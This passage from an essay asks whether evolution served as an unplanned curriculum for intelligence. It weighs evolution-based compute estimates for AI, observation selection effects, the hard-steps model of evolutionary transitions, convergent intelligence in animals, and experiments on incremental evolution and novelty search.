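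This is a plausible incremental path, since each stage keeps and builds on earlier ones. Bennett calls it a model, meaning a useful first approximation, and not a theory. He deliberately focuses on humans but doesn't claim that only our ancestors acquired these abilities, because similar ones often evolve independently. He also notes that evolution can only tinker, unlike an electrician, who can plan the wiring of a whole house. The beginning of the series is open to debate. *Evolution of bilaterian central nervous systems* (Holland, Carvalho and colleagues, 2013) considers whether central nervous systems had a single origin.

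However, the table lists abilities, not the tasks that would make up a curriculum. To derive a curriculum from it, we would have to know which challenges made each ability worth having and whether they would have had the same effect in another order. We can learn something from fossils and living relatives about when a brain structure appeared, but much less about why. In the voltage example, television had to suit the existing supply, but engineers could have built it for a different one. Likewise, the fact that reinforcing was built on steering in our ancestors doesn't mean every intelligent system needs the same foundation.

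### Is "curriculum" more than a label?

One could object that any history looks like a course of study to someone who knows how it ended. Suppose ten thousand people read library books at random for twenty years, and one of them becomes a good lawyer. Her reading list will look like a legal education, and may really have taught her what she knows. But nobody would say the library had a law curriculum, and the other readers' lists would show how little reading there tended to lead to law.

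Like the library, evolution had no foresight and didn't aim at intelligence. Under pressure from parasites and predators, selection favored whatever helped an organism survive, whether that was a thicker shell, a faster life cycle or a larger brain. Most lineages never evolved intelligence, and some moved away from it. A sea squirt, one of our closest invertebrate relatives, has a simple brain as a swimming larva and breaks down most of it after settling on a rock.

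These facts weaken the case for a curriculum less than they seem to. A curriculum that nobody planned has no foresight by definition. The lineages that stayed simple show that graded challenges don't guarantee intelligence, just as 33 of Zaman's 50 populations of coevolving hosts never evolved EQU. But those lineages don't show whether intelligence can arise without such challenges.

Evolution's lack of an aim is a more serious problem. A school can leave out whatever doesn't serve its purpose, while evolution's "lessons" included everything that happened to our ancestors, useful or not. We can call some of these events steps towards intelligence only in hindsight.

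Calling earlier challenges a curriculum explains something when it supports the prediction that removing them, or breaking the link between them, will make the later ability rarer. This is close to GoodAI's condition that earlier tasks must save work on later ones. Avida's parasites meet this standard, because EQU disappeared without them and hosts became less complex when the parasites stopped responding. The varying goals meet it only partly. Related goals saved time and unrelated ones rarely did, but the goals didn't get harder. The citrate-eating bacteria don't meet it. Earlier mutations made the later ability easier to evolve, but the bacteria faced the same task every day, so they followed an incremental path without a curriculum.

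The corresponding experiment for human intelligence would require a second Earth where vertebrates evolved without predators, rivals or changes in climate. We have good reason to think that our ancestors' brains developed through useful intermediate steps, and that other organisms supplied some of the selection pressure. We do not know whether those pressures formed a sequence that made intelligence easier to reach, or whether many different histories would have worked as well.

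## Why was evolution slow, and how much of its cost could be avoided?

Evolution took roughly 600 million years to get from the first nervous systems to human intelligence. No laboratory can wait that long, so the objection from evolution works only if engineers can run a comparable search with far fewer resources or avoid most of it. Some ways of doing this would require outside information about the goal, which a curriculum supplies. Those that would require only a better search method are no argument for a curriculum.

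### Information per generation

The only feedback in natural selection is how many descendants each organism leaves. If half of all offspring die before they reproduce, whether each one survives provides one bit of information. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argues on this basis that a mammalian gene pool can acquire at most one bit per generation. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor six or seven million years ago, or about 300,000 human generations. Under this limit, selection has since added at most 300,000 bits (less than 40 kilobytes) to our ancestors' gene pool. The human genome has room for about 750 megabytes (three billion letters at two bits each).

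Yudkowsky adds that the limit also holds for species that reproduce sexually. The physicist David MacKay reached a different conclusion with a simple model. A genome in this model is a row of G sites, each right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. In every generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. Without sex, the population gains about one right site per generation at best, unless its genomes are still little better than random. If the organisms mix their genes, the gain is about

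0.62 × √(G f (1 − f)),

where f is the fraction of sites that are already right. With a million sites, half of them right, this comes to about 310 sites per generation. Getting every site right takes about 2,500 generations with sex and on the order of a million without it.

Sex makes such a difference because selection tests many organisms at once. If two organisms in an asexual population have different useful mutations, their descendants compete, and one of the mutations usually disappears. Sexual reproduction can combine both mutations in one descendant, so the population can benefit from many of the tests instead of only one.

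MacKay's result and Wilf and Ewens's short search times both depend on the assumption that each improvement helps regardless of the others. Where genes help only in combination, mixing also breaks up good combinations, so the gain is smaller. Selection also has to remove harmful mutations just to preserve what a species already has. By Yudkowsky's figure of one copying error per 100 million letters, each new copy of a human genome contains about 30 errors, although most are probably harmless.

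One bit per generation is therefore probably too strict a limit for animals like us. But even a few hundred bits is little information to gain from a whole generation of lives. Turing saw the same problem in teaching by reward and punishment alone.

### Blind mutations and lost lessons

Mutations also occur without regard to what an organism needs. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that evolution keeps producing the same mutations even when they have reliably been lethal, and that it makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations. The claim about similarities may be too strong, since Watson and Szathmáry argue that past selection can make some useful changes more likely.

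In neural networks, calculating which changes would help takes far less computation than testing each one. Suppose a network has a million adjustable numbers, and an engineer wants to know how a small change to each would affect the error. Testing them one at a time takes about a million runs of the network. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, provides all million answers with about as much computation as three runs. Evolution does somewhat better than one-at-a-time testing because a population tries many mutations in parallel, but each trial is much noisier, since an animal with an excellent new gene can still die in a flood.

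What an animal learns is mostly lost when it dies, so in most species each generation has to relearn whatever is not inborn. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty that bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Her chicks would not have inherited the trick, though they might have copied it.

In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) compares the few years a child takes to become remarkably intelligent with the nearly four billion years of evolution, which is about 10⁹ times as long. He concludes that researchers should invest more in evolutionary methods, because most of the computation behind human intelligence took place during evolution. His conclusion doesn't follow if much of that computation was wasted.

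Much of evolution's long search was probably unnecessary for producing intelligence, because most selection was for other things, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom also note that intelligence has drawbacks. A larger brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. When selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, which delays any later improvement that depends on it.

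### Counting evolution's operations

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate all this. They reasoned that testing each candidate takes the most computing in artificial evolution, since it may require simulating the candidate's brain as it develops and learns, so they counted neurons and ignored the rest of the organism. The world contains about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to allow for other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in all.

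The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second, and a realistic model of the neuron's electrical activity takes about 1.2 million. The most detailed models take up to 10,000 times more, while models that treat groups of neurons as units might take as little as one operation per neuron per second. A computer would have to run the simulation a billion times faster than real time to cover a billion years of evolution in one year.

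Shulman and Bostrom estimate the required computing power at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a mistake, because 10²⁵ neurons at one operation per second each, sped up a billion times, require 10³⁴. The corrected figure also fits their remark that a century of hardware progress would not close the gap. They started from a supercomputer performing 10¹⁶ operations per second and assumed tenfold growth every 6.7 years, which would reach almost 10³¹ in a century.

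These figures are speeds for a run lasting one year. Multiplying the corrected lower figure and the upper figure by the number of seconds in a year gives a total of 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

The other well-known estimate comes from a report on when AI might transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considered several biological quantities that might indicate how much computation this would take. One of them, the "evolution anchor", is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons:

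- Neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- About 10²¹ nematodes (tiny worms) are alive at any time.
- A nematode's nervous system performs about 10⁴ operations per second.

The worms therefore perform about 10²⁵ operations per second, which over 10¹⁶ seconds gives a total of 10⁴¹ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, today's seven billion humans would contribute slightly less than the worms, but there were far fewer humans for nearly all of history. Cotra therefore treated the average ancestor as roughly a nematode.

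This total agrees with the lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but the agreement means less than it seems to, because both estimates multiply the number of small animals by a guess at what their nervous systems compute. Neither measures how much searching evolution did. A large majority of the worms and insects alive at any time had no descendants in the human line, although Cotra calls the animals "our ancestors". The deaths of those worms and insects provided no information about which mutations would have improved a primate's brain. If only the populations that led to humans count, the total could be many orders of magnitude smaller.

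Cotra gave reasons to adjust the number in both directions. The number leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and for the simplest early animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. But engineers could use smaller populations and less noisy measures of fitness. She left the figure unchanged, describing this as "an easy fudge" that might balance the omissions. She gave it a spread of about five orders of magnitude and only a small weight in her forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes her anchors as "intuitively compelling guesses", which seems about right for this one.

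Both totals are also based on the assumption that evolution on Earth was reasonably typical. If most planets like ours never produce intelligence, the totals would have to include the failed attempts.

### The cost of the surroundings

Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) raises a different objection, that rerunning evolution would require simulating the world as well as the neurons, because a brain responds to what its owner sees and touches. Similarly, a program that learns Go needs a simulated board. Sempere didn't know how detailed the world would have to be. He estimated that the game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, while a planet with a realistic atmosphere might need far more than any existing supercomputer can provide.

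Cotra's estimate of 10²⁵ operations per second for nervous systems is equivalent to about 2 × 10¹⁰ per square metre of the Earth's surface. Using the same amount of computation for the environment would be enough to run a copy of Minecraft on every 25 square metres of the planet, and would only double the total. Doubling makes no practical difference to an estimate that is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. However, this would leave only 10,000 operations per second for each worm's surroundings, which may be too little if every grain of soil matters.

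Shulman and Bostrom had already answered a version of this objection in 2012. They accepted that simulating a physically exact world would take far too much computation, but doubted that the environment most like nature is the best one for evolving intelligence. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning and leave out most of the physics. It might also test an animal's competence using far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime.

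The reply is plausible, since programs already learn a great deal in simple settings such as board games. But it changes the argument, because the objection from evolution relies on a process that is known to have worked, and evolution in a much simpler world is not known to produce general intelligence. Someone also has to design the simpler world, and choosing what it rewards already provides some guidance.

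### What an engineer could leave out

Many of evolution's costs have a cheaper substitute. The table separates substitutes that improve the search method from those that add guidance.

| Cost to evolution | Substitute | Source of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected mutations | Calculate gradients | Search method |
| Repeated lethal mutations | Record them and avoid them | Search method |
| Accidental deaths of good designs | Test candidates under controlled conditions | Search method |
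| Skills that die with the learner | Copy the trained network | Search method |
| Skills that each learner must discover | Teach what others already know | Guidance |
| Selection for unrelated traits | Select for the wanted ability | Guidance about the goal, but not the route |
| Populations stuck at local optima | Try more unusual designs | Search method |
| Populations stuck at local optima | Set a series of gradually harder tests | Guidance, as a planned curriculum |
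| Evolving metabolism and growth | Use electricity and manufactured hardware | Neither, because the problem is smaller |

Gradient-based search uses the same score as the search it replaces and requires no information about which task should come next. But it relies on small changes that can improve the score, so it helps little with parity. A better search method can speed up progress through intermediate steps, but it doesn't create those steps.

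Copying appears in two rows because the source of the skill matters. If engineers copy a trained network and continue from there, the new network starts with everything the old one learned on its own, as if Betty's chicks had hatched knowing how to bend wire. If the network instead learns from people who already have the skill, it receives guidance in GoodAI's sense. Language models learn much of what they know this way, since they train on human writing.

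Selecting directly for intelligence requires someone to decide what counts as intelligence and how to measure it. This defines the goal but doesn't have to specify the steps toward it. Dawkins's weasel program, for example, had a fixed target and no curriculum. But every worm would score zero on a test of abstract reasoning, so selection would have no basis for favoring the more promising ones. The test would also need questions easy enough for worms. An engineer could put easy and hard questions into one test and use it throughout, as Lenski and colleagues did in Avida. That provides an incremental path without a sequence of tasks. The engineer could also start with easy questions and add harder ones later, which is a planned curriculum. Shulman and Bostrom mention "a smooth progression of increasingly difficult intelligence tests" as a way to avoid local optima, but they don't estimate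 how much it would save.

The computation avoided by skipping the evolution of metabolism is easy to subtract twice. Both estimates of the computation evolution required include only nervous systems, so they already leave out the evolution of cells. That process took billions of years and involved enormous numbers of organisms. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar microbes are alive today, compared with 10¹⁹ insects.

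An engineer can skip more of evolution by starting at a later stage. Hannun describes a range of starting points, from a simulated chemistry in which replication itself must emerge to ordinary machine learning, where people choose the network and the training method. Later starts need less computation but more assumptions, and a wrong assumption can prevent intelligence from emerging. He thinks a digital equivalent of the first large multicellular organisms might be the best compromise, since biologists understand them fairly well and they already had much of evolution's machinery. His comparison relies on his own rough judgement of how complex organisms were at each point, so it only suggests where to look.

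Shulman and Bostrom concluded that an engineer could probably use many orders of magnitude less computation than evolution did, but they had no basis for saying whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They also didn't estimate how much of it would come from better methods and how much from guidance, so the size of the possible saving is not evidence for a curriculum.

### Fewer than 10²⁶ operations

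By late 2026, these estimates could be compared with a figure for actual AI training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that Kaplan's company, Anthropic, had trained most of the Claude language models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They included some of the most capable models of the time. The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and that many of the models needed considerably less. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

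The evolution anchor is 10¹⁵ times larger, but the two numbers measure different things, so we can't conclude that engineers got highly capable machines with that much less computation than evolution used.

Cotra's figure covers evolution's whole search, including every animal that died without offspring. Kaplan's covers the training of individual models and leaves out failed experiments, earlier models and the work of the researchers who invented the methods. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research institute Epoch AI, gives some idea of the wider spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this includes running its models for customers as well as research. Even if the whole search behind a model took a million times as much computation as its training, the total would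 be 10³² operations, still a billion times less than the evolution anchor.

The units differ too. Anthropic can count the operations its computers perform, but the operations in a worm's nervous system have to be estimated. The number assigned to each neuron depends on how much of its chemistry matters for thought, and Shulman and Bostrom's range for that choice alone covers ten orders of magnitude. The results also differ, since evolution produced animals that find food, heal wounds and raise young, and Anthropic was not trying to build an animal.

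It may be fairer to compare training with a single human life, since each is the education of one learner. Cotra estimated that a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a hundred times that. Part of the difference comes from the amount of material, since by Cotra's calculation a person would need about a hundred lifetimes to read the text used to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020.

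This comparison has the opposite fault, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a network usually starts with random numbers. Cotra doubted that a human lifetime was the right guide because she thought that, if it were, companies with enough money would probably have built a transformative system already. Still, the computation used to train the models of 2026 is much closer to that of a human lifetime than to her total for evolution, whether or not those models are transformative in her sense.

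Better search methods must explain some of the gap, because nobody could train a network of this size by random mutation with a similar amount of computation. But the models also learned from text written by people whose brains evolved. Some of evolution's 10⁴¹ operations therefore contributed to the models too, so the factor of 10¹⁵ between the two totals does not measure how much more efficient engineers are than evolution.

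## Does our own evolution show that an unplanned path is likely to succeed?

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth without a plan doesn't show that an unplanned process has a reasonable chance of producing it. The objection from evolution relies on this one planet, which would be fair evidence if someone had chosen it at random and then checked what lived there. But because of the observation selection effect, anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on their own planet.

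### Two universes that look the same from inside

Imagine two universes, each with a trillion planets on which life has begun. In the first, each planet has a one in two chance of producing an intelligent species. In the second, the chance is one in a billion. The first universe will contain about 500 billion intelligent species and the second about a thousand. Members of all these species can look back on a long, unplanned history that led to them.

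A visitor who landed on a random planet and met an intelligent species there would have strong evidence of being in the first universe, because such a meeting is 500 million times as likely there as in the second. The planet's inhabitants don't have this evidence, because in both universes every species that looks for intelligence on its own planet finds it.

The symmetry depends on the number of planets. If each universe had only one, the second would almost certainly be uninhabited, so the existence of anybody would be a good reason to believe we were in the first. The real universe is probably large enough for the symmetry to hold, since the observable part has roughly 10²⁴ stars.

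Philosophers disagree about whether the inhabitants learn anything from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

In their example, a coin toss determines whether ten people exist or a thousand, each alone in a numbered room. You are one of them, but you haven't seen your number. Under the self-sampling assumption, both outcomes are equally likely at this point. If you then learn that you are in room 7, the ten-person outcome becomes 100 times as likely as the other, because everyone in the small group has a number from 1 to 10 but only 1% of the large group does. Under the self-indication assumption, you start out considering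 the thousand-person outcome 100 times as likely, and seeing the number 7 makes the odds even.

The self-indication assumption makes the first universe 500 million times as likely, because it has 500 million times as many intelligent species. The rule doesn't favour the quickest possible evolution, though. If intelligence usually arose early in a planet's life, few species would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old, as we do. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such strong conclusions about biology from almost no biological evidence. The rule also has the odd consequence that anyone who gives even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

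Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence alone shouldn't change our estimate of how likely an unplanned path is to succeed. Any answer then has to come from the details of how evolution happened.

### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo considered what the selection effect means for training machines by contrasting two hypotheses about learners that improve in small steps. Under the easy paths hypothesis, many environments would lead such a learner to general intelligence, while under the hard paths hypothesis few would, and most would leave it stuck at a local optimum with narrow skills. Our ancestors' environment evidently did lead to general intelligence, but intelligent beings would find this true of their own ancestors' environment under either hypothesis.

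Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously partly because of the history of AI. People had once expected a program to need something like general intelligence to master chess, but the programs that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft were good only at their own games. Some readers replied that human language might already give machines an easy path. Ngo also listed features that may have steered our ancestors towards general intelligence, including large groups, cooked meat, the need to coordinate a hunt, sexual selection, a long childhood, the benefits of teaching and of catching rule-breakers, dexterous fingers, vocal ability and sharp senses. If all of these were needed together, designers might struggle to reproduce them.

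How rare the combination is depends on whether its features tend to occur together. If each of the ten features occurred independently in a tenth of animal lineages, all ten would occur together in one lineage in ten billion. But some of them probably go together. Teaching, coordinating and catching cheats are more useful in large groups, and a long childhood leaves time for teaching. If the ten came in three independent bundles, each found in a tenth of lineages, the figure would be one in a thousand. Nobody knows which features were necessary, and any successful lineage will have some that look essential in retrospect.

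Ngo imagines an animal species with as many neurons as a human but no extra weight or energy needs, which removes one obvious obstacle to evolving intelligence. Its body stays the same while its brain evolves, away from humans, for a hundred million years or so. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it under these conditions. Ngo expected that most would not get as far as advanced mathematics or scientific laws. Some species live alone and gain little from communication. Others can't handle complex tools, or would soon exploit other animals so well that further intelligence brought no benefit.

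This is a guess about an experiment nobody can run, and Ngo pointed out that the selection effect complicates it. Chimpanzees might well succeed, but they share most of our history, so their success would tell us little about other starting points. Even more distant animals share some older features with us. If sexual selection is essential, for example, many species in the experiment would already have it, but a machine's training environment might lack it.

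The failure of other animals to develop human-level intelligence is also weak evidence. Elephants are social, live long and can handle objects, but they didn't develop it. Ngo remarked that if they had, they would now be asking why primates had not.

### Rare steps before a deadline

The dates of evolution's major steps provide some evidence even after allowing for the selection effect. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. How long evolution takes has little to do with how long stars burn, so it would be a coincidence if the two times were typically about the same. If evolution typically took much less time, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter therefore favoured the remaining possibility, that evolution typically takes far longer than stars last. In that case most planets run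 out of time, and intelligence tends to appear late on the few where it appears at all.

Carter attributed the long wait to a few hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) defines a hard step as one that is unlikely in the time available but would eventually happen given unlimited time. For example, throwing two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws of a die but hard with only a dozen, when the chance is about 24%.

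When several hard steps all succeed before a deadline, they tend to take about equally long, however hard each one is. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this in *The Great Filter* (1998) with someone who has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error, one after another. Each dial has ten numbers.

| Lock | Expected time without a deadline | Average time when all five open within the hour |
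|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left at the end | | 14 minutes |

The last two locks take the same average time, although one is ten times as hard as the other. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take about a quarter of an hour in the extremely rare cases when it opened in time.

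This happens because a very hard step is almost equally likely to occur at any moment before the deadline. Suppose that n hard steps must occur in order, and that each has a constant small chance per year, λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ. The chance of completing them all within t years is approximately

λ₁λ₂⋯λₙ tⁿ / n!

The λ's determine how many planets succeed but hardly affect when they do. On the successful planets, the dates of the steps resemble n random points on a line, which divide it into n + 1 parts of equal average length. The time left after the last step is therefore about as long as the average gap between steps.

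Carter used this result to estimate the number of hard steps. Our arriving halfway through the available time would have pointed to only one, or perhaps two. But later climate research suggested that the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot in about a billion years, which means we arrived about five-sixths of the way through. This points to five steps, although Carter thought anything from four to eight would fit. His six candidates were the origin of life (which he suggested might have happened on Mars), photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and humans.

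The dates limit the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. If we arrived after 4.5 billion of 5.6 billion available years, the chance of arriving at least this early with n hard steps is (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. This is about 21% for seven steps, 1% for twenty and less than one in a billion for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolution of intelligence can't have depended on hundreds of lucky breaks. But one extremely lucky break would be consistent with the same dates as a moderately lucky one.

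They also infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, some six million years ago. If there were five hard steps and the last has just happened, the chance that another occurred in those six million years is about one in 200. The time since the first nervous systems is a hundred times as long, and the chance that it includes at least one other hard step is about 44%. This longer period matters most to engineers, because they can skip the origin of life and of complex cells.

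### How rare were the steps?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, used the dates of up to four steps (life, complex cells, sex, and intelligence with language) to estimate how long each typically takes, rather than assuming that the steps were hard and counting them. They began with a very broad range of typical times, from about five minutes to 10¹⁹ years, and gave each tenfold interval in it the same probability. They then revised these probabilities using the dates, correcting for the fact that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study them.

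For all four steps, this table gives the probability that a planet like Earth has a better chance of producing intelligence than the figure at the top of each column:

| | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before considering the dates | 18% | 39% | 71% |
| After considering the dates | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

The dates make quick steps implausible, since a step that typically takes a million years would hardly have taken a billion. But we can't use them to tell slow steps from extremely slow ones, because both would produce the same dates on planets where the steps happened. Much of the researchers' pessimism therefore depends on the longest waiting time they were willing to consider. To get even odds that a planet like Earth has more than a 10% chance of success, they would have had to assume from the start that no step typically takes more than about four billion years.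 They call such limits unrealistic, with some justification.

They considered such long waits because a transition may resemble a search tree with no signals along the way. They suggest that language might be an example, if it depended on a combination of mutations that brought no benefit individually. They also mention researchers who think that language evolved gradually under selection, in which case the wait could have been much shorter. It is therefore difficult to estimate how lucky our ancestors were without knowing whether selection rewarded the intermediate steps.

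Charles Lineweaver, who reviewed the paper, raised a different objection. According to Inference, he seems to accept the low estimates for Earth but sees no good reason to think that life elsewhere goes through the same transitions. The astronomer Carl Sagan had argued earlier that if there are enough routes to intelligence, it can be likely that one succeeds even though each is improbable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if much easier routes existed, we should expect to have evolved by one of them.

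The hard-steps model also does not easily explain why we live around a star like the Sun. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) state in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that the chance of completing n hard steps rises as time to the nth power. Red dwarf stars last about a hundred times as long as the Sun. With five hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for that long would be ten billion times as likely to produce intelligence, so nearly all intelligent species should live around red dwarfs, mostly in the distant future. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that such planets must be very hostile to complex life. Hanson and colleagues suggest that expanding civilisations will fill the universe and prevent later species from evolving. Either explanation may be right, but the model needs an addition of this kind to fit our own position.

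### Waiting for oxygen

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. In their view, intelligence arrived late because the Earth became suitable for it late. The highest-altitude permanent settlements suggest that humans need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reached this level reliably only about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though much less. Each step may have been fairly likely once the environment allowed it.

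Each step seems to have happened only once, which is one reason to think that the steps were improbable. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for this. The first is that traces of other occurrences have disappeared. The structures that plants and most algae use for photosynthesis come from one ancient merger between a cell and a bacterium, but a group of amoebae called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures separately, roughly 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three such species. If they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

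The second explanation is that the first lineage to take a step may leave no room for others. For example, human-level intelligence might have evolved several times among our close relatives before our own species drove the others to extinction.

Living things produced the oxygen, so its rise would be niche construction on a planetary scale. If that rise was only a matter of time, an unplanned path to intelligence could be quite likely on planets like ours. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether it was, and they don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Oxygen makes large brains possible but doesn't make them useful. Mills and colleagues also note that a better environment removes an obstacle but doesn't explain the innovation that follows.

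Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a similar idea by assuming that the last two transitions could not happen until oxygen levels were high enough. This made quick transitions more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability still fell on chances below one in 10¹².

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson (2025) replies to Mills and colleagues that without hard steps, it is hard to explain why the major transitions are roughly evenly spaced, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps to be about as long as the time the Earth has left. This is a reasonable point, but the evidence consists of about half a dozen uncertain dates for events that people selected because they seemed important. Hanson calculated in 1998 that if the steps were hard, the gaps should have a standard deviation of at least 76% of their average. The gaps on the list used by Mills and colleagues average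 0.84 billion years with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion, so they are more regular than Hanson's calculation predicts. With so few dates, this could be chance, or people who draw up such lists may prefer events that are far apart.

Telescopes may eventually provide better evidence. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if Mills and colleagues are right, but rare if the origin of life or of photosynthesis was a hard step.

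### Intelligence in other animals

Everything necessary for our intelligence must have evolved at least once among our ancestors, but it didn't have to evolve anywhere else. Convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve similar abilities, is therefore evidence that those abilities are not extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Crows make tools from sticks and leaves, pass on ways of using them, and deceive rivals who might steal their food. Parrots are another example among birds. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have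 some sense of number, and dolphins evolved complex brains in the sea. Chimpanzees and other apes add less to this argument, because they inherited much of their intelligence from ancestors we share.

Birds and mammals also seem to have evolved some of their brain circuits separately. In 2025 Fernando García-Moreno and his colleagues found that sensory circuits with similar functions in chicks, geckos and mice contain neurons that form in different brain regions and at different times in the embryo. This suggests that the circuits became similar because they do similar work. But Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues reported in the same year that birds share most of their types of inhibitory neurons (neurons that dampen the activity of others) with mammals and reptiles, so the new circuits apparently evolved partly from older types of cells.

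Such shared components limit what we can infer from convergence. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that a common ancestor already had. Similarly, Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence in octopuses, birds and mammals may depend on some obscure feature of their wormlike ancestor that was extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. All these animals also evolved on the same planet, which may be unusually favourable to intelligence.

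We couldn't detect another possibility from the dates. The first nervous system to evolve on a planet may occupy the available niches and prevent others from developing. If most such early designs can't support human-level intelligence, evolution will get stuck at a local optimum on most planets, and the few where such intelligence does evolve will have a history like ours.

We also don't know how far crows or octopuses are from human intelligence. Their brains may work in ways that evolution can't easily extend, just as a chess program doesn't become a general thinker when it gets better at chess. The fact that no other living species has reached our level is only weak evidence that getting from their level to ours is hard. Humans spread across the planet very quickly by evolutionary standards, so the first species to develop a civilisation would have been alone even if crows would have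 caught up in another ten million years.

Evolution proves that an unplanned process can produce human intelligence. Convergent evolution also makes it likely that, on a planet like ours, animals with simple nervous systems will eventually evolve into something as clever as a crow. We don't know how often evolution gets from there to human intelligence.

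## Do planned stages work better than stages that arise on their own?

Researchers can't rerun evolution with planned stages, but they can train simulated robots and other artificial agents on a hard task directly, lead them to it through planned stages, or put them in a system where stages arise without a plan.

### Easier versions of a hard task

Gomez and Miikkulainen (1997), in *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior*, evolved neural networks to control a simulated predator hunting prey. The predator could sense the prey only at close range. In the hardest version, the prey used a head start to get out of range and then kept moving, so the predator had to remember where it had gone.

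Evolution failed when it started with the hard version of the task. Almost all the early networks did equally badly, so selection had little basis for choosing among them, and the population tended to settle on mechanical habits such as moving back and forth. Gomez and Miikkulainen then began with prey that stood still, gradually lengthened the prey's head start, and finally made the prey faster. The networks learned to catch the prey in each version before moving on to the next. Evolution then produced predators that could handle the hard version, and their behaviour was also more general.

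After many generations on one task, a population consists mostly of near-copies of its best member, so selection has little variation to act on when the task changes. Gomez and Miikkulainen therefore kept the best network at each transition and evolved a new population of modifications to it.

Planning suits this experiment well because the hard chase differs from the easy one mainly in two quantities, and it is obvious which way to change each to make the chase harder. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, cite the experiment as an example of a carefully designed series of tasks. They object that such training requires close knowledge of the problem, and that for an ambitious goal nobody may be able to work out the right steps in advance.

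### When the score leads away from the goal

Some problems are deceptive, meaning that pursuing a higher score leads away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out, so you have to push them further in before you can get free.

Their main experiment used simulated robots in a maze. An evolved neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. In the goal-directed version, a robot's score depended on how close to the goal it finished. The hard maze has dead ends that stop just short of the goal, and the correct route first leads away from it. A robot stuck in a dead end therefore scores better than one that has completed only the first part of the correct route, and selection discards the more promising robot.

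Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the distance to the goal. It rewards a robot for finishing far from where other robots have finished. The novelty of a robot x is

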